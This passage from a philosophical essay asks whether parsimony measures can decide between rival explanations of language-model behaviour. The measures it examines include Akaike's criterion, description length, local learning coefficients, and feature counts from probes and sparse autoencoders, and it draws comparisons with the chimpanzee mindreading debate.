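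### Silence and denial

A description of what a network does leaves open what else it may be doing, unless the description includes "only." The philosopher Elliott Sober draws the same distinction between two versions of Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not posit more than we need. Someone with no evidence for an extra faculty neither asserts nor denies that it exists under the razor of silence, but says that it is absent under the razor of denial. Morgan meant his canon as a razor of denial.

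In *The probabilistic turn*, a chapter of *Ockham's Razors* (2015), Sober gives a simple argument for silence. Let A be the claim that a network completes a familiar pattern when asked where Anna will look for her keys, and let B be the claim that it tracks what Anna believes. The probability of both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The probability of "A and B" is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. The second factor cannot be more than 1, so "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. Sober writes, "Silence reduces your risk of error." Dropping B usually makes the claim more probable, and never less probable.

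This is correct, but A and "A and B" are not rivals, since anyone who accepts both claims also accepts A. By the same reasoning it would be safer still to drop A and make no claim about the network. The real rival to "A and B" is "A without B", and these two divide the probability of A between them:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

Suppose A has a probability of 0.9, and B has a probability of 0.7 if A is true. Then "A and B" has a probability of 0.63, and "A without B" has a probability of 0.27. A sceptic who denies B, the claim that the network tracks beliefs, has chosen the less probable of the two. If the probability of B given A were 0.1, the figures would be 0.09 and 0.81, and the sceptic would have chosen the more probable one. A is more probable than "A and B" in both cases, as it has to be, so we can't use that inequality to decide whether to deny B.

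Evidence can change how likely B is. Suppose we accept A and start with odds of 9 to 1 against B. Researchers then alter the story about Anna in ways that should disrupt a familiar pattern. Assume that a network that also tracks beliefs would answer an altered story correctly 90 per cent of the time, and one that only completes patterns would do so 30 per cent of the time. Each correct answer then triples the odds in favour of B. Two correct answers make the odds even, as long as the results are independent under each hypothesis.

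Psychologists have found that people tend to overlook the difference between leaving a cause unmentioned and denying that it is present. *Inside Ockham's Razor* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo) uses the example of an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Fault A would cause both problems. Alternatively, fault B could make the clock run slow and fault C could make it skip hours. If the faults occur independently and always produce their effects, the probabilities before anyone looks at the clock are as follows.

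| How common each fault is | A, compared with B and C (silent about other faults) | A without B or C, compared with B and C without A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of clocks | 20% and 4% | 12.8% and 3.2% |
| 80% of clocks | 80% and 64% | 3.2% and 12.8% |

When faults are rare, the single-fault explanation is better whether or not we count the absent faults. When faults are common, it is better only if we ignore the absent ones. If we count them, the two-fault explanation is four times as probable, because a clock usually has each fault and the single-fault explanation requires two to be absent. In three studies with 982 participants in total in the United States, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo asked people to compare explanations that stated which causes were absent. People tended to ignore the absent causes, so they sometimes preferred the simpler explanation when it was less probable. The bias weakened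 when the absences were necessary for the effects or had effects of their own.

Denying that a network has a second process is similarly risky if training often produces more than one way of reaching the same answer. Morgan could defend such a denial with the premise about new advantages that Clatterbuck and Sober identify. Someone who denies that a transformer has a faculty needs a comparable premise about training, and that premise does not follow from probability theory.

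### When simple models help and when they mislead

Scientists also value simplicity for reasons that do not depend on whether a particular faculty exists. Dubova and colleagues review these reasons in a 2025 *PNAS* article and distinguish two forms of parsimony. A model is parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes or variables, and parsimonious by constraints if it can fit only a narrow range of possible data. A model can be parsimonious in one way but not the other. Quantum electrodynamics, the physics of light and charged matter, has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions. "It predicts the next token" is close to the opposite, since it has one component and is compatible with any text.

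Dubova and colleagues argue that parsimony improves predictions when the simplifying assumptions are right. If most new drugs do nothing, assuming that an untested drug has no effect is a good start. There is also little evidence that complex models do better than simple ones at predicting whether offenders will commit another crime.

A simple model is misleading when its assumptions are wrong. The estimated relationship between the price of a LEGO set and the minimum age printed on its box can be positive, negative or zero, depending on whether the model includes variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. The errors can also spread to later research. In a computer simulation, scientists who chose experiments at random learned more than those who used mistaken models to choose them.

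The most surprising evidence is that models with more adjustable parameters than data points can predict well. Statisticians long expected such models to fit the noise in their data and so predict badly, and popular criteria such as Akaike's penalise extra parameters. Dubova and colleagues show four curves, with highest powers of 1, 3, 20 and 1,000, fitted to data from a cubic equation, whose highest power is 3. Both the third-power and the thousandth-power curves predict well. As the number of parameters grows, the prediction error rises and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

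A defender of parsimony can reasonably reply that the curve with a thousand powers probably predicts well because the fitting procedure steers it towards a smooth solution, an effect called implicit regularisation. On this view, the preference for simplicity has moved from the number of parameters to the method of choosing them. Dubova and colleagues accept much of this and suggest judging the parsimony of the whole modelling process. They also report that researchers can sometimes compress a successful complex model into a simpler one that is just as accurate, although fitting the simpler model directly to the data gives worse results. Simplicity may therefore be valuable even when starting with a simple model is a mistake. It is still unclear how well very large models predict in entirely new settings.

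This is a defence of simplicity as a guide to accurate prediction. A short theory may also be worth having because it is easy to use. Small decision trees, for example, have helped doctors decide which accident victims to treat first. But short theories are not always easy to use. A formula with a single parameter can trace the outline of an elephant, and academic economists have misread a regression with only one variable.

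We can treat a simpler explanation of a network as more likely to be true only if we have reason to think that training favours simple mechanisms. Implicit regularisation towards smooth functions is a candidate reason, but smoothness is a property of how outputs change with inputs. If pattern completion and belief tracking gave the same output for every possible input, they would be equally smooth. A pressure on the parameters themselves, such as weight decay, could still favour whichever mechanism produced those outputs with smaller parameters, and that might be belief tracking.

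## Can parameter count or description length rank explanations?

A network's parameter count cannot rank rival explanations of its behaviour, because they are all explanations of the same network. If the chatbot that answered the question about Anna's keys has 70 billion parameters, it has 70 billion whether it completed a familiar pattern or kept track of what Anna believed. We could compare the number of parameters each process would use, but only after working out how the network would carry out each one.

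Explanations do differ in description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. But psychological explanations are so short that the choice of language can change which one is shorter.

### Akaike's criterion

Statisticians penalise parameters when they compare models, which may look like a reason to count a network's. The best-known penalty comes from Hirotugu Akaike, who in 1973 proposed scoring a model by

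AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and L is the probability the model gives the data when those parameters have their best-fitting values. A lower score is better. The 2k term guards against models that merely fit noise in the data. Akaike proved that the formula gives an unbiased estimate of predictive accuracy, according to the entry on Ockham's razor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

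Here k counts the adjustable parameters in the researcher's model of the chatbot, not the chatbot's own parameters. Suppose a researcher gives a chatbot 200 altered versions of the story about Anna, 40 of each of five kinds, and it gets 36, 35, 37, 34 and 36 right. In one model, the chatbot tracks beliefs and is equally reliable on all five kinds, so the only parameter is a single success rate. In another, the chatbot completes patterns, and some kinds of story are more common in the training text than others, so the model needs five success rates. The first model scores 140.6 and the second 147.3, and the lower score favours belief tracking. If the chatbot had instead got 40, 40, 40, 29 and 29 right, the total would be the same and the first model would still score 140.6, but the second would score 104.1 and be strongly favoured.

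Akaike's criterion also differs from Morgan's canon. Sober, in *Parsimony and models of animal minds*, describes the canon as a preference about kinds of parameters, while Akaike's formula only counts them. Counting parameters can even favour the higher explanation. Some researchers argue that chimpanzees read minds, on the grounds that this one hypothesis covers many experiments that would otherwise each need their own behavioural rule. Their opponents can reply that mind reading is a more complicated process than any of those rules.

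Clatterbuck's *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) argues that Sober's use of model selection does not answer the sceptics, and instead applies model selection criteria to the chimpanzees' own mental models of behaviour. The AI equivalent would treat the network as the model and its parameter count as k. This is reasonable, since training fits a network to data, but raw parameter count is a poor measure of a trained network's complexity.

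### Counting the parameters that matter

Like the thousandth-power curve described earlier, a neural network can have far more parameters than training examples and still predict well. The same network can also memorise randomly assigned labels. The statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995 why such networks don't fit the noise in real data, and Mingard, Rees and colleagues report in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) that there is still no consensus on the answer. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that predicted best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data.

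Breiman also asked what a network's "effective number of parameters" is. One answer comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure how precisely the data pin the parameters down. Take all the parameter settings near the trained ones that raise the loss by less than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this region shrinks too, and leaving aside a logarithmic factor,

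V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is u² + v², both parameters have to be right, and λ is 1. If the loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so only their sum matters and λ is ½. If the data determined all d of a network's parameters in this way, λ would be d/2, and redundancy makes it smaller. λ is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

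Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds only for much smaller networks. Researchers estimate λ by shifting the parameters at random and measuring how much the loss rises. Lau and colleagues' estimates matched the known values for networks of up to 100 million parameters that perform only linear operations. They had no known values for other networks, so they used those estimates only to compare similar models.

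In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) checked larger models, using Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the parameters to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by a set amount. Models with a higher estimated λ reached that limit with less rounding, and over much of training the relationship was almost a straight line (R² = 0.98).

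More recent evidence is less encouraging. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) found that the standard method of estimating λ moves each parameter of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model by several times its own size. This changes the model's predictions, so the method no longer describes the neighbourhood of the trained network. The paper then used a different method to estimate λ for each of the model's 144 components on a bracket-matching task. The rank correlation between these estimates and the effect of removing each component was 0.64, but it fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

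Even a perfect estimate of λ would describe the network or one of its components, so rival explanations of the same component would get the same value. Ji and colleagues point out that these measurements alone cannot show which computation a change in λ reflects. Researchers can use the coefficient to help rank two mechanisms they have already identified, as in small networks trained on modular addition, but not to determine which of them a chatbot uses.

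### The shortest program

Description length measures the explanations themselves. Its purest form is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object x on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. The shortest program for a typical random string is about as long as the string itself. No procedure can compute K in general, so researchers approximate it, often with file compression methods.

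A hypothesis should not win by being short and predicting nothing. The two-part version of minimum description length therefore adds the cost of recording the data D with the help of the hypothesis H:

total length = L(H) + L(D | H)

If a hypothesis H gives an outcome the probability p, recording that outcome takes log₂(1/p) bits. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* gives the example of a coin that lands HTTHHT. The hypothesis that someone fixed the coin to produce this sequence saves six bits compared with the hypothesis that the coin is fair, because it makes every toss certain. But specifying the sequence takes six bits, so the total is no shorter.

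L(H) still depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal programming languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This holds because anyone can run a U program in V by putting an interpreter for U in front of it, and vice versa. The constant is the length of the longer interpreter and does not depend on x, so it hardly matters when x is a gigabyte of data.

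The constant c may be larger than the difference in length between two psychological explanations. If A is shorter than B in one language, the theorem guarantees that A is also shorter in the other only when the gap is more than 2c. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language takes many thousands of bits, while two psychological explanations may differ by a few hundred. We can also invent a language that has a single symbol for whichever explanation we prefer.

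Everyday language can also make a complex explanation seem simple. Yudkowsky notes that people find it easier to explain lightning by an angry god than by Maxwell's equations, although a program that simulates the equations would be far shorter than one that simulates an angry mind. Anger seems simple because our listeners already know what it is.

### Forty words or one concept

The same thing happens with explanations of chatbots. Two researchers might disagree about why a chatbot refuses some requests. One thinks it refuses any request containing one of 40 trigger words, while the other thinks it represents some requests as harmful and refuses those.

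We can measure the length of both explanations in a language of 65,536 words, where each word takes 16 bits. Suppose both need five words, or 80 bits, to state that the chatbot refuses requests of a certain kind. Listing the 40 trigger words adds 640 bits, for a total of 720. If "harmful" is a word in the language, using it instead adds 16 bits, for a total of 96.

If the language has no word for "harmful", the second researcher has to spell it out. The definition must cover weapons, fraud, self-injury and so on, with exceptions for people such as a parent who asks which household chemicals are poisonous. If twelve clauses of ten words each are enough, the definition takes 1,920 bits and the whole explanation takes 2,000, so the list of trigger words is now much shorter than the explanation that uses harm. With these figures, the ranking reverses once the definition needs more than 40 words.

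We should also count the bits needed to record the data. If the trigger words predict 90 per cent of the chatbot's decisions and harm predicts 98 per cent, recording each decision takes about 0.47 bits with the trigger words and 0.14 bits with harm.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Total for 1,000 requests | Total for 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger words | 720 | 1,189 | 5,410 |
| Harm, as a single word | 96 | 237 | 1,510 |
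| Harm, spelled out | 2,000 | 2,141 | 3,414 |

Beyond about 3,900 requests, the harm explanation gives the shorter total in both languages, because it predicts better and there is enough data for that to outweigh the choice of language. But Morgan's canon isn't needed there, since it is meant for choosing between explanations that fit the evidence equally well. When they do, more data adds the same length to both totals, so the ranking can still depend on the language however much data we have.

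One could try to base the description language on what the network already represents. The network may already represent harm for other purposes, such as predicting how characters in a story will react. A refusal process could then use that representation, adding only one word to the description. This is plausible because developers usually teach refusals by fine-tuning a network that has already learned from a vast amount of text. Fine-tuning can also be a very small change. Urdshals and colleagues cite a case in which 200 adjustable numbers were enough to bring a model with 335 million parameters to about 90 per cent of full performance on a new task.

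I think the most sensible way to choose a language is to build it from concepts the network already represents, but this makes the ranking depend on the network. "Harmful" would have a shorter description for a network that already represents harm than for one that does not. Researchers would have to look inside each network before they could say which explanation was lower.

### Do networks prefer simple functions?

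A preference for short explanations would be somewhat justified if networks tended towards simple solutions. Mingard and colleagues found a strong tendency of this kind in small networks.

The researchers studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The researchers set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. To approximate the Kolmogorov complexity K of a function, they measured how far a compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers.

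The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K), while the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the network produces each level of complexity about equally often. A particular function of complexity 30 is about a million times as likely as a particular function of complexity 50, but there are about a million times as many functions of complexity 50. Picking functions uniformly at random would almost always give a complex one.

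The group then trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and one chosen at random will, on average, predict the other half no better than chance. The trained networks did much better than chance when the correct function was simple.

To check that the bias was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex ones. The networks then predicted simple functions much less accurately. Networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern.

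The bias helps only when the right answer is fairly simple. In an article for the University of Oxford, Louis writes that the networks do no better than guessing when averaged over all possible functions, and that the bias is too general to explain why some architectures beat others. The experiments also used small networks that sort inputs into categories. Mingard and colleagues think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training algorithm introduces.

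Even if large transformers have the same bias, it does not justify preferring the shorter psychological explanation. Like the tendency towards smooth functions, the bias concerns only which output goes with which input, so it cannot favour either of two mechanisms that always give the same outputs. If two mechanisms differ on some inputs, the bias is a reason to expect the simpler function, but "simpler" here means that the outputs compress well, not that a psychologist can describe the mechanism in few words. The bias does count against the idea that a network has stored thousands of unrelated answers when a compact rule would fit the training data equally well. But that rule may involve beliefs or harm, and most people would call that the higher explanation.

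The local learning coefficient is closer to what a defender of the canon needs, because two mechanisms for the same function can have different coefficients. *Patterning* (2026) explains that, among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian inference favours the one with the lower coefficient. However, developers train networks by gradient descent, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question" whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. If it does, we would have reason to expect the mechanism with the lower coefficient, even if it takes longer to describe in English.

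### The weakest hypothesis

Short hypotheses may not be the best for prediction. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) argues for choosing the weakest hypothesis, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities while still fitting the examples. A short hypothesis isn't necessarily weak. For example, "all things are blue crabs" is short but rules out almost everything.

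In Bennett's formal system, a hypothesis is a set of basic statements. Its length is the number of statements in it, and its weakness is the number of permitted combinations of statements that include it. In one constructed case, the hypotheses {z} and {j, k} both fit the examples. {z} is shorter, but two of the six combinations Bennett lists include it, while four include {j, k}. Choosing the shortest hypothesis therefore gives {z}, as minimum description length recommends, while choosing the weakest gives {j, k}.

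Bennett proves that choosing the weakest hypothesis gives the best chance of generalising if all tasks are equally likely. In a small experiment, a program learned binary addition and multiplication from some of the 16 possible examples. After 14 examples of addition, the weakest hypothesis got all 16 right in 68 per cent of trials, and the shortest did so in 24 per cent. Across settings, the weakest hypothesis generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest.

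The assumption about tasks is a serious limitation. Mingard and colleagues argue that deep networks succeed partly because real tasks are not a random sample of all possible tasks. Like description length, weakness also depends on the vocabulary, because adding or removing basic statements changes the number of combinations to count.

Weakness also doesn't rank the trigger-word explanation of the chatbot's refusals against the harm explanation. Each specifies a decision for every request, so each allows exactly one pattern of decisions, and they are equally weak. A weaker hypothesis would be that the chatbot refuses requests containing the 40 words and may refuse others too. Bennett's rule that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary" is close to Sober's razor of silence. Bennett's rule gives us a reason neither to claim nor to deny that the chatbot represents harm, whereas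 Morgan meant his canon as a rule for denying higher faculties.

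## Can the representations an explanation posits be counted?

Rival explanations of a behaviour often posit different numbers of inner states, and one could call the explanation that posits fewer the lower one. Animal psychologists have tried something like this in a long dispute over chimpanzees. Some think chimpanzees read minds, meaning that they form beliefs about what others see or know. Others think chimpanzees only read behaviour, predicting what others will do from cues such as posture and the position of a barrier. Both camps have claimed to posit less, and each has a point because they count different things.

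### Food behind a barrier

Dominant chimpanzees take whatever food they can and punish subordinates who compete for it. In a 2000 experiment, Hare, Call and Tomasello put a dominant and a subordinate on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food, one in the open and one behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant. They let the subordinate in slightly before the dominant, and it tended to go for the hidden piece.

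Fitzpatrick describes the controls in *The Primate Mindreading Controversy*. Subordinates had no preference when the barrier was transparent, so they did not simply like food near barriers. They still chose the hidden piece when the dominant's door stayed shut until they had chosen, so they were not reacting to the dominant's movements. In a follow-up study, subordinates went for the food more often when the dominant had not seen the experimenters place it.

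Povinelli and Vonk replied that none of this is evidence of mind reading. A subordinate can work out what a dominant sees only from things it can observe, and it could predict the dominant's behaviour directly from those observations. It might follow the rule that dominants seldom go for food when an opaque barrier stands between the food and their eyes. Tomasello and Call objected that each experiment would then need its own rule. Fletcher and Carruthers counted at least nine rules needed by a 2007 version of the behaviour-reading account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), and later experiments would add more.

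### Nine links or six

The psychologist Andrew Whiten used thirst to show how positing a single inner state can reduce the number of links in an explanation. Going without water, eating dry food and receiving an injection of salt water each make a rat drink more, press a lever for water more often and tolerate more bitterness in the water. We could link each cause directly to each effect, which takes nine links. Or we could link each cause to one inner state, thirst, and link thirst to each effect, which takes six. Thirst is then an intervening variable, a state that stands between what happens to the animal and what it does.

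Connecting each of m causes directly to each of n effects takes m × n links, while connecting them through a single inner state takes m + n. With two causes and two effects, there are four links either way, so the inner state doesn't reduce the number. With ten of each, it reduces the number from 100 to 20.

A chimpanzee that classes a rival as having seen the food could similarly group many cues together and make many predictions from that one classification. Clatterbuck, in *Using causal models to think about mindreading*, quotes Whiten's view that such models are "more economical of representational resources". The same reasoning applies to the chatbot that answered the question about Anna's keys. A story can indicate in many ways that Anna missed the move (she went out, fell asleep or had her back turned), and a user can ask where she will look, what she will say or whether she will be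 surprised.

But mind reading reduces only the number of links. The chimpanzee with direct links has three inner states, one for each cue, while the mind reader has four, because it also represents a mental state. Povinelli and Vonk made this point when they argued that mind reading cannot be the more parsimonious explanation, since a mind reader still has to keep track of all the behaviour. Fitzpatrick concludes that the two sides use different kinds of simplicity. Mind reading has more psychological unity, while behaviour reading needs fewer kinds of mental representation.

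Counting links also treats every part as equally complex, although, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, one unifying process may be more complex than each of the simple ones it replaces. Suppose that forming and updating the inner state adds as much complexity as c extra links. With three cues and three responses, the mind reader needs 6 + c links, so it is simpler only if c is less than 3. With ten of each, it is simpler even if c is as high as 79, but nobody has a way to measure c in a chimpanzee.

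### Sober's objection

Sober would count only the adjustable parameters in the researcher's model, not links or inner states. In Sober's example, the behaviour-reading model has six parameters, two for each of three beliefs the subordinate might hold: that there is an opaque barrier, that there is a transparent barrier, and that the dominant was present at the hiding. For each belief, one parameter is the probability that the subordinate takes the food when it holds the belief, and the other is the probability that it takes the food when it doesn't. The mind-reading model has two parameters, the probability that the subordinate takes the food if it believes the dominant saw it and the probability if it believes the dominant didn't.

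Under Akaike's criterion, four extra parameters are worth adding only if they make the data more than e⁴ (about 55) times as probable. Each new kind of experiment may increase the mind-reading model's advantage in parsimony.

Sober has to assume that the physical set-up determines what the subordinate believes to get these numbers, because nobody observes a chimpanzee's beliefs. We could similarly add a belief about the barrier and assume that it always leads to the belief about what the dominant saw, and the model would still have two parameters. The criterion therefore does not depend on how many representations are in the chain.

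Behavioural data have a similar limit. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, notes that we cannot tell from the frequencies of one stimulus and one response whether there are two variables between them, one or none. Two responses are more informative. In experiments by Melis and colleagues, chimpanzees stealing food from a person preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one, and a silent trapdoor to a noisy one. Sober suggests giving the same animals both tasks in quick succession. If one belief about being noticed lies behind both choices, an animal that makes the right choice in one task should be more likely to make it in the other, even after we allow for the stimuli. If the animals instead follow separate rules about tunnels and trapdoors, we should expect no such connection.

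Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, replies that a behaviour reader could have a unifying concept too. It might class being out of sight and being silent together as ways of avoiding detection, in the sense that litmus paper detects acid. It would then pass both tasks without any concept of a mind, and the two hypotheses would posit the same number of inner states. Andrews concludes that mind reading changes the content of what the animal knows about behaviour, and that the behaviour-reading hypothesis doesn't remove a variable. If so, we couldn't choose between the hypotheses by counting inner states, even if we could count them perfectly.

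### More features than neurons

Researchers can examine a transformer's inner states directly, but they don't find one part for each representation. A neuron, a single number the network computes, often responds to several unrelated things, and a single representation is usually spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the network's activity. A direction is a fixed proportion among the neurons' numbers, such as the first rising twice as much as the second while the third falls.

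A list of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Two directions picked at random typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, where 1 means they are identical. If 50 features are active at full strength, their combined interference with another feature is typically about √50/64, or 0.11, which a network can tolerate. With 4,000 active, the interference is about 1, as large as the signal. As long as most features are inactive most of the time, a network can therefore store many more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

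The number of neurons in a network does not tell us how many features it has. Elhage and colleagues showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training a tiny network to compress five input numbers into two and then restore the original five. When the inputs were almost never zero, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. With the same architecture, it kept four when each input was zero 80 per cent of the time, and all five at 90 per cent, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

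### What a probe can show

Researchers often look for a particular representation by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's internal activity. To look for a record of what Anna knows, they could run a chatbot on 10,000 stories and have her watch the keys being moved in half of them. They would save the activity at the last token of each story, train the probe on most of the stories and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the new stories, the activity carries information about whether Anna watched.

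The test on new stories is essential because a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers and checks whether it exceeds a threshold, can generally fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples if each consists of 4,096 numbers. Even a successful test doesn't show that the chatbot uses the information, because something that an early block added to the lists can remain readable long after it has stopped mattering. The probe may also be picking up a trace of the phrase "while she is away". The number of properties that probes can find depends partly on how many properties researchers think to look for.

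Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activity represents a property, of which the first two match the definition given earlier:

- Information: the activity correlates with the property well enough for a probe to succeed.
- Use: removing the information makes the network worse at its task.
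- Misrepresentation: putting the information in where it doesn't belong makes the network treat the input as having the property.

A probe tests only the first of these. To test the third, researchers could record the relevant activity while the chatbot reads a story in which Anna watches the move, then copy it in while the chatbot reads one in which she is away. If the chatbot now answers "in the coat pocket", it has misrepresented what Anna saw. Researchers have similarly edited a board-game network's inner model of the board, which changed the moves it predicted.

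Even if all three tests are passed, the dispute about chimpanzees can still arise, because the copied activity might represent Anna's belief or only the cues that go with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an intermediate possibility, which Apperly and Butterfill call registration. An animal that tracks registrations records where each agent last saw each object. This is enough to pass some false-belief tests, but it doesn't capture the different ways someone can think of the same thing. For example, if Anna sees her neighbour leave the building and doesn't know that the neighbour is the thief, a system that only tracked registrations would struggle to predict that she expects to find the thief still inside.

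Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who works on animal and artificial minds, suggests checking whether an animal can keep learning to use new cues as evidence of the same mental state. We could give the chatbot a story in which Anna is away but watches the room on her phone. If the feature that usually marks her as having seen the move also activates, it stands for something more general than her presence in the room.

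### Building a dictionary of features

Probes find only what researchers look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that extracts features without a list of properties to start from. Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and save its activity at one place in the network, which gives a list x of d numbers for each token. The autoencoder then converts x into a much longer list f of m numbers, most of them zero, and tries to rebuild x from f:

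f = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = Bf + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and A, B, a and b are parameters that training adjusts. In the original method, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term measures the error in rebuilding x, and the second penalises activity in f, so the autoencoder learns to represent each x with a few active entries of f. Each column of B is a direction in the model's activity, and the columns form a dictionary of features. Researchers read the passages in which a feature is most active, give it a label such as "legal language", and test the label by strengthening or suppressing the feature while the model writes.

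Researchers choose m, the maximum number of entries in the dictionary, before training begins. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three, one each for letters, digits and strings that encoded ordinary text. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues built dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in the sample they checked.

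The penalty itself encourages this splitting. Suppose the model represents a digit in a base64 string by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "base64" and one for "digit". A dictionary that keeps them separate needs two active features, which gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A dictionary with a single feature for "digit in base64" can use their sum, which has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Once the dictionary has room for the combined feature, training favours it, even though the model built it from two parts.

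In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether any dictionary gives a unique and complete list of features that have no smaller parts. They moved features from large dictionaries into smaller ones. Some replaced similar features already there, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, and it split many of them into parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Even the entries in large dictionaries therefore aren't the smallest units.

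Dictionaries of the same size also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same activity from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and found that only about 30 per cent of the features were shared. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activity rather than as a list of what the model really uses. Song and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. With suitable design choices, they matched the features of separately trained dictionaries with an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. Better agreement would make counts easier to repeat, but researchers would still choose m.

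The method also rests on assumptions about what a feature is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that using a sparse autoencoder means assuming that features are directions and are rarely active. Some newer designs, which discard weak activity, also assume that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision".

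These choices can change which explanation counts as lower. Suppose that, in a small dictionary, the belief-tracking explanation of the answer about Anna involves 5 features and the familiar-pattern explanation involves 12. In a larger dictionary, the belief features might split into 60, by person, object and place, while the pattern features grow only to 30. The familiar-pattern explanation would then be the lower one, even though the mechanism was the same.

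### Kinds of representation and their order

Counting kinds of representation would avoid some of this, because splitting a feature for places into a thousand features for particular places doesn't add a new kind. It would also be closer to Morgan's canon, which is about kinds. A genetics example from Sober shows why numbers alone may matter little. If every gene in a set has the same effect on an organism's chance of survival, a model needs only two parameters, a baseline and the effect of one gene, however many genes there are.

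Someone still has to decide what the kinds are. "Where Anna last saw the keys" could be a fact about a place, about Anna's eyes or about her mind. And if a language model already represents beliefs for other purposes, as it may also represent harm, using those representations to answer the question about Anna would add no new kind.

Order is a more principled way to sort representations. Sober defines a first-order mental state as one that is not about any mental state, and a second-order state as one about a first-order state. A dog's belief that there is a bone in the yard is first-order, and its belief that its owner sees it digging is second-order. Representational simplicity, one of the definitions Voudouris lists, treats first-order processes as simpler. Voudouris traces this idea to the philosopher Peter Carruthers.

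Carruthers applied this ranking to animals that seem to know when they are unsure. In some experiments, monkeys judge whether a patch of dots is dense or sparse, and they can press a third key to skip the trial. They tend to skip the difficult trials, which could mean that they represent their own uncertainty. In *Meta-cognition in Animals* (2008), Carruthers argued that first-order states of different strengths are enough to explain this, so an uncertain monkey need not have any thought about its uncertainty. On his account, a borderline patch produces only a weak belief that the dots are dense, and so only a weak urge to press the "dense" key. The monkey skips the trial because its wish to avoid the penalty for a mistake is stronger.

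Order has an advantage over counting because it doesn't change when features split. However finely a dictionary divides the features for keys and drawers, they are still about keys and drawers. Higher-order representations also plausibly depend on lower-order ones, since a system can hardly represent Anna's belief about the keys without representing the keys. *We don't need a microscope to explore the chimpanzee's mind* (2004), by Povinelli and Vonk, similarly argues that in chimpanzees a system for reading minds would depend on one for reading behaviour.

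But this dependence gives no reason to think that a system with first-order states lacks second-order ones. Sober argues that a default against second-order states needs evidence, for example that few organisms have them, and that the canon is meant to apply before anyone has such evidence. Assuming the default without that evidence would have, in a phrase Sober borrows from Bertrand Russell, "all the advantages of theft over honest toil". The assumption is even harder to defend for a language model, because its training text is full of people's beliefs about each other.

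### A language model's reports about itself

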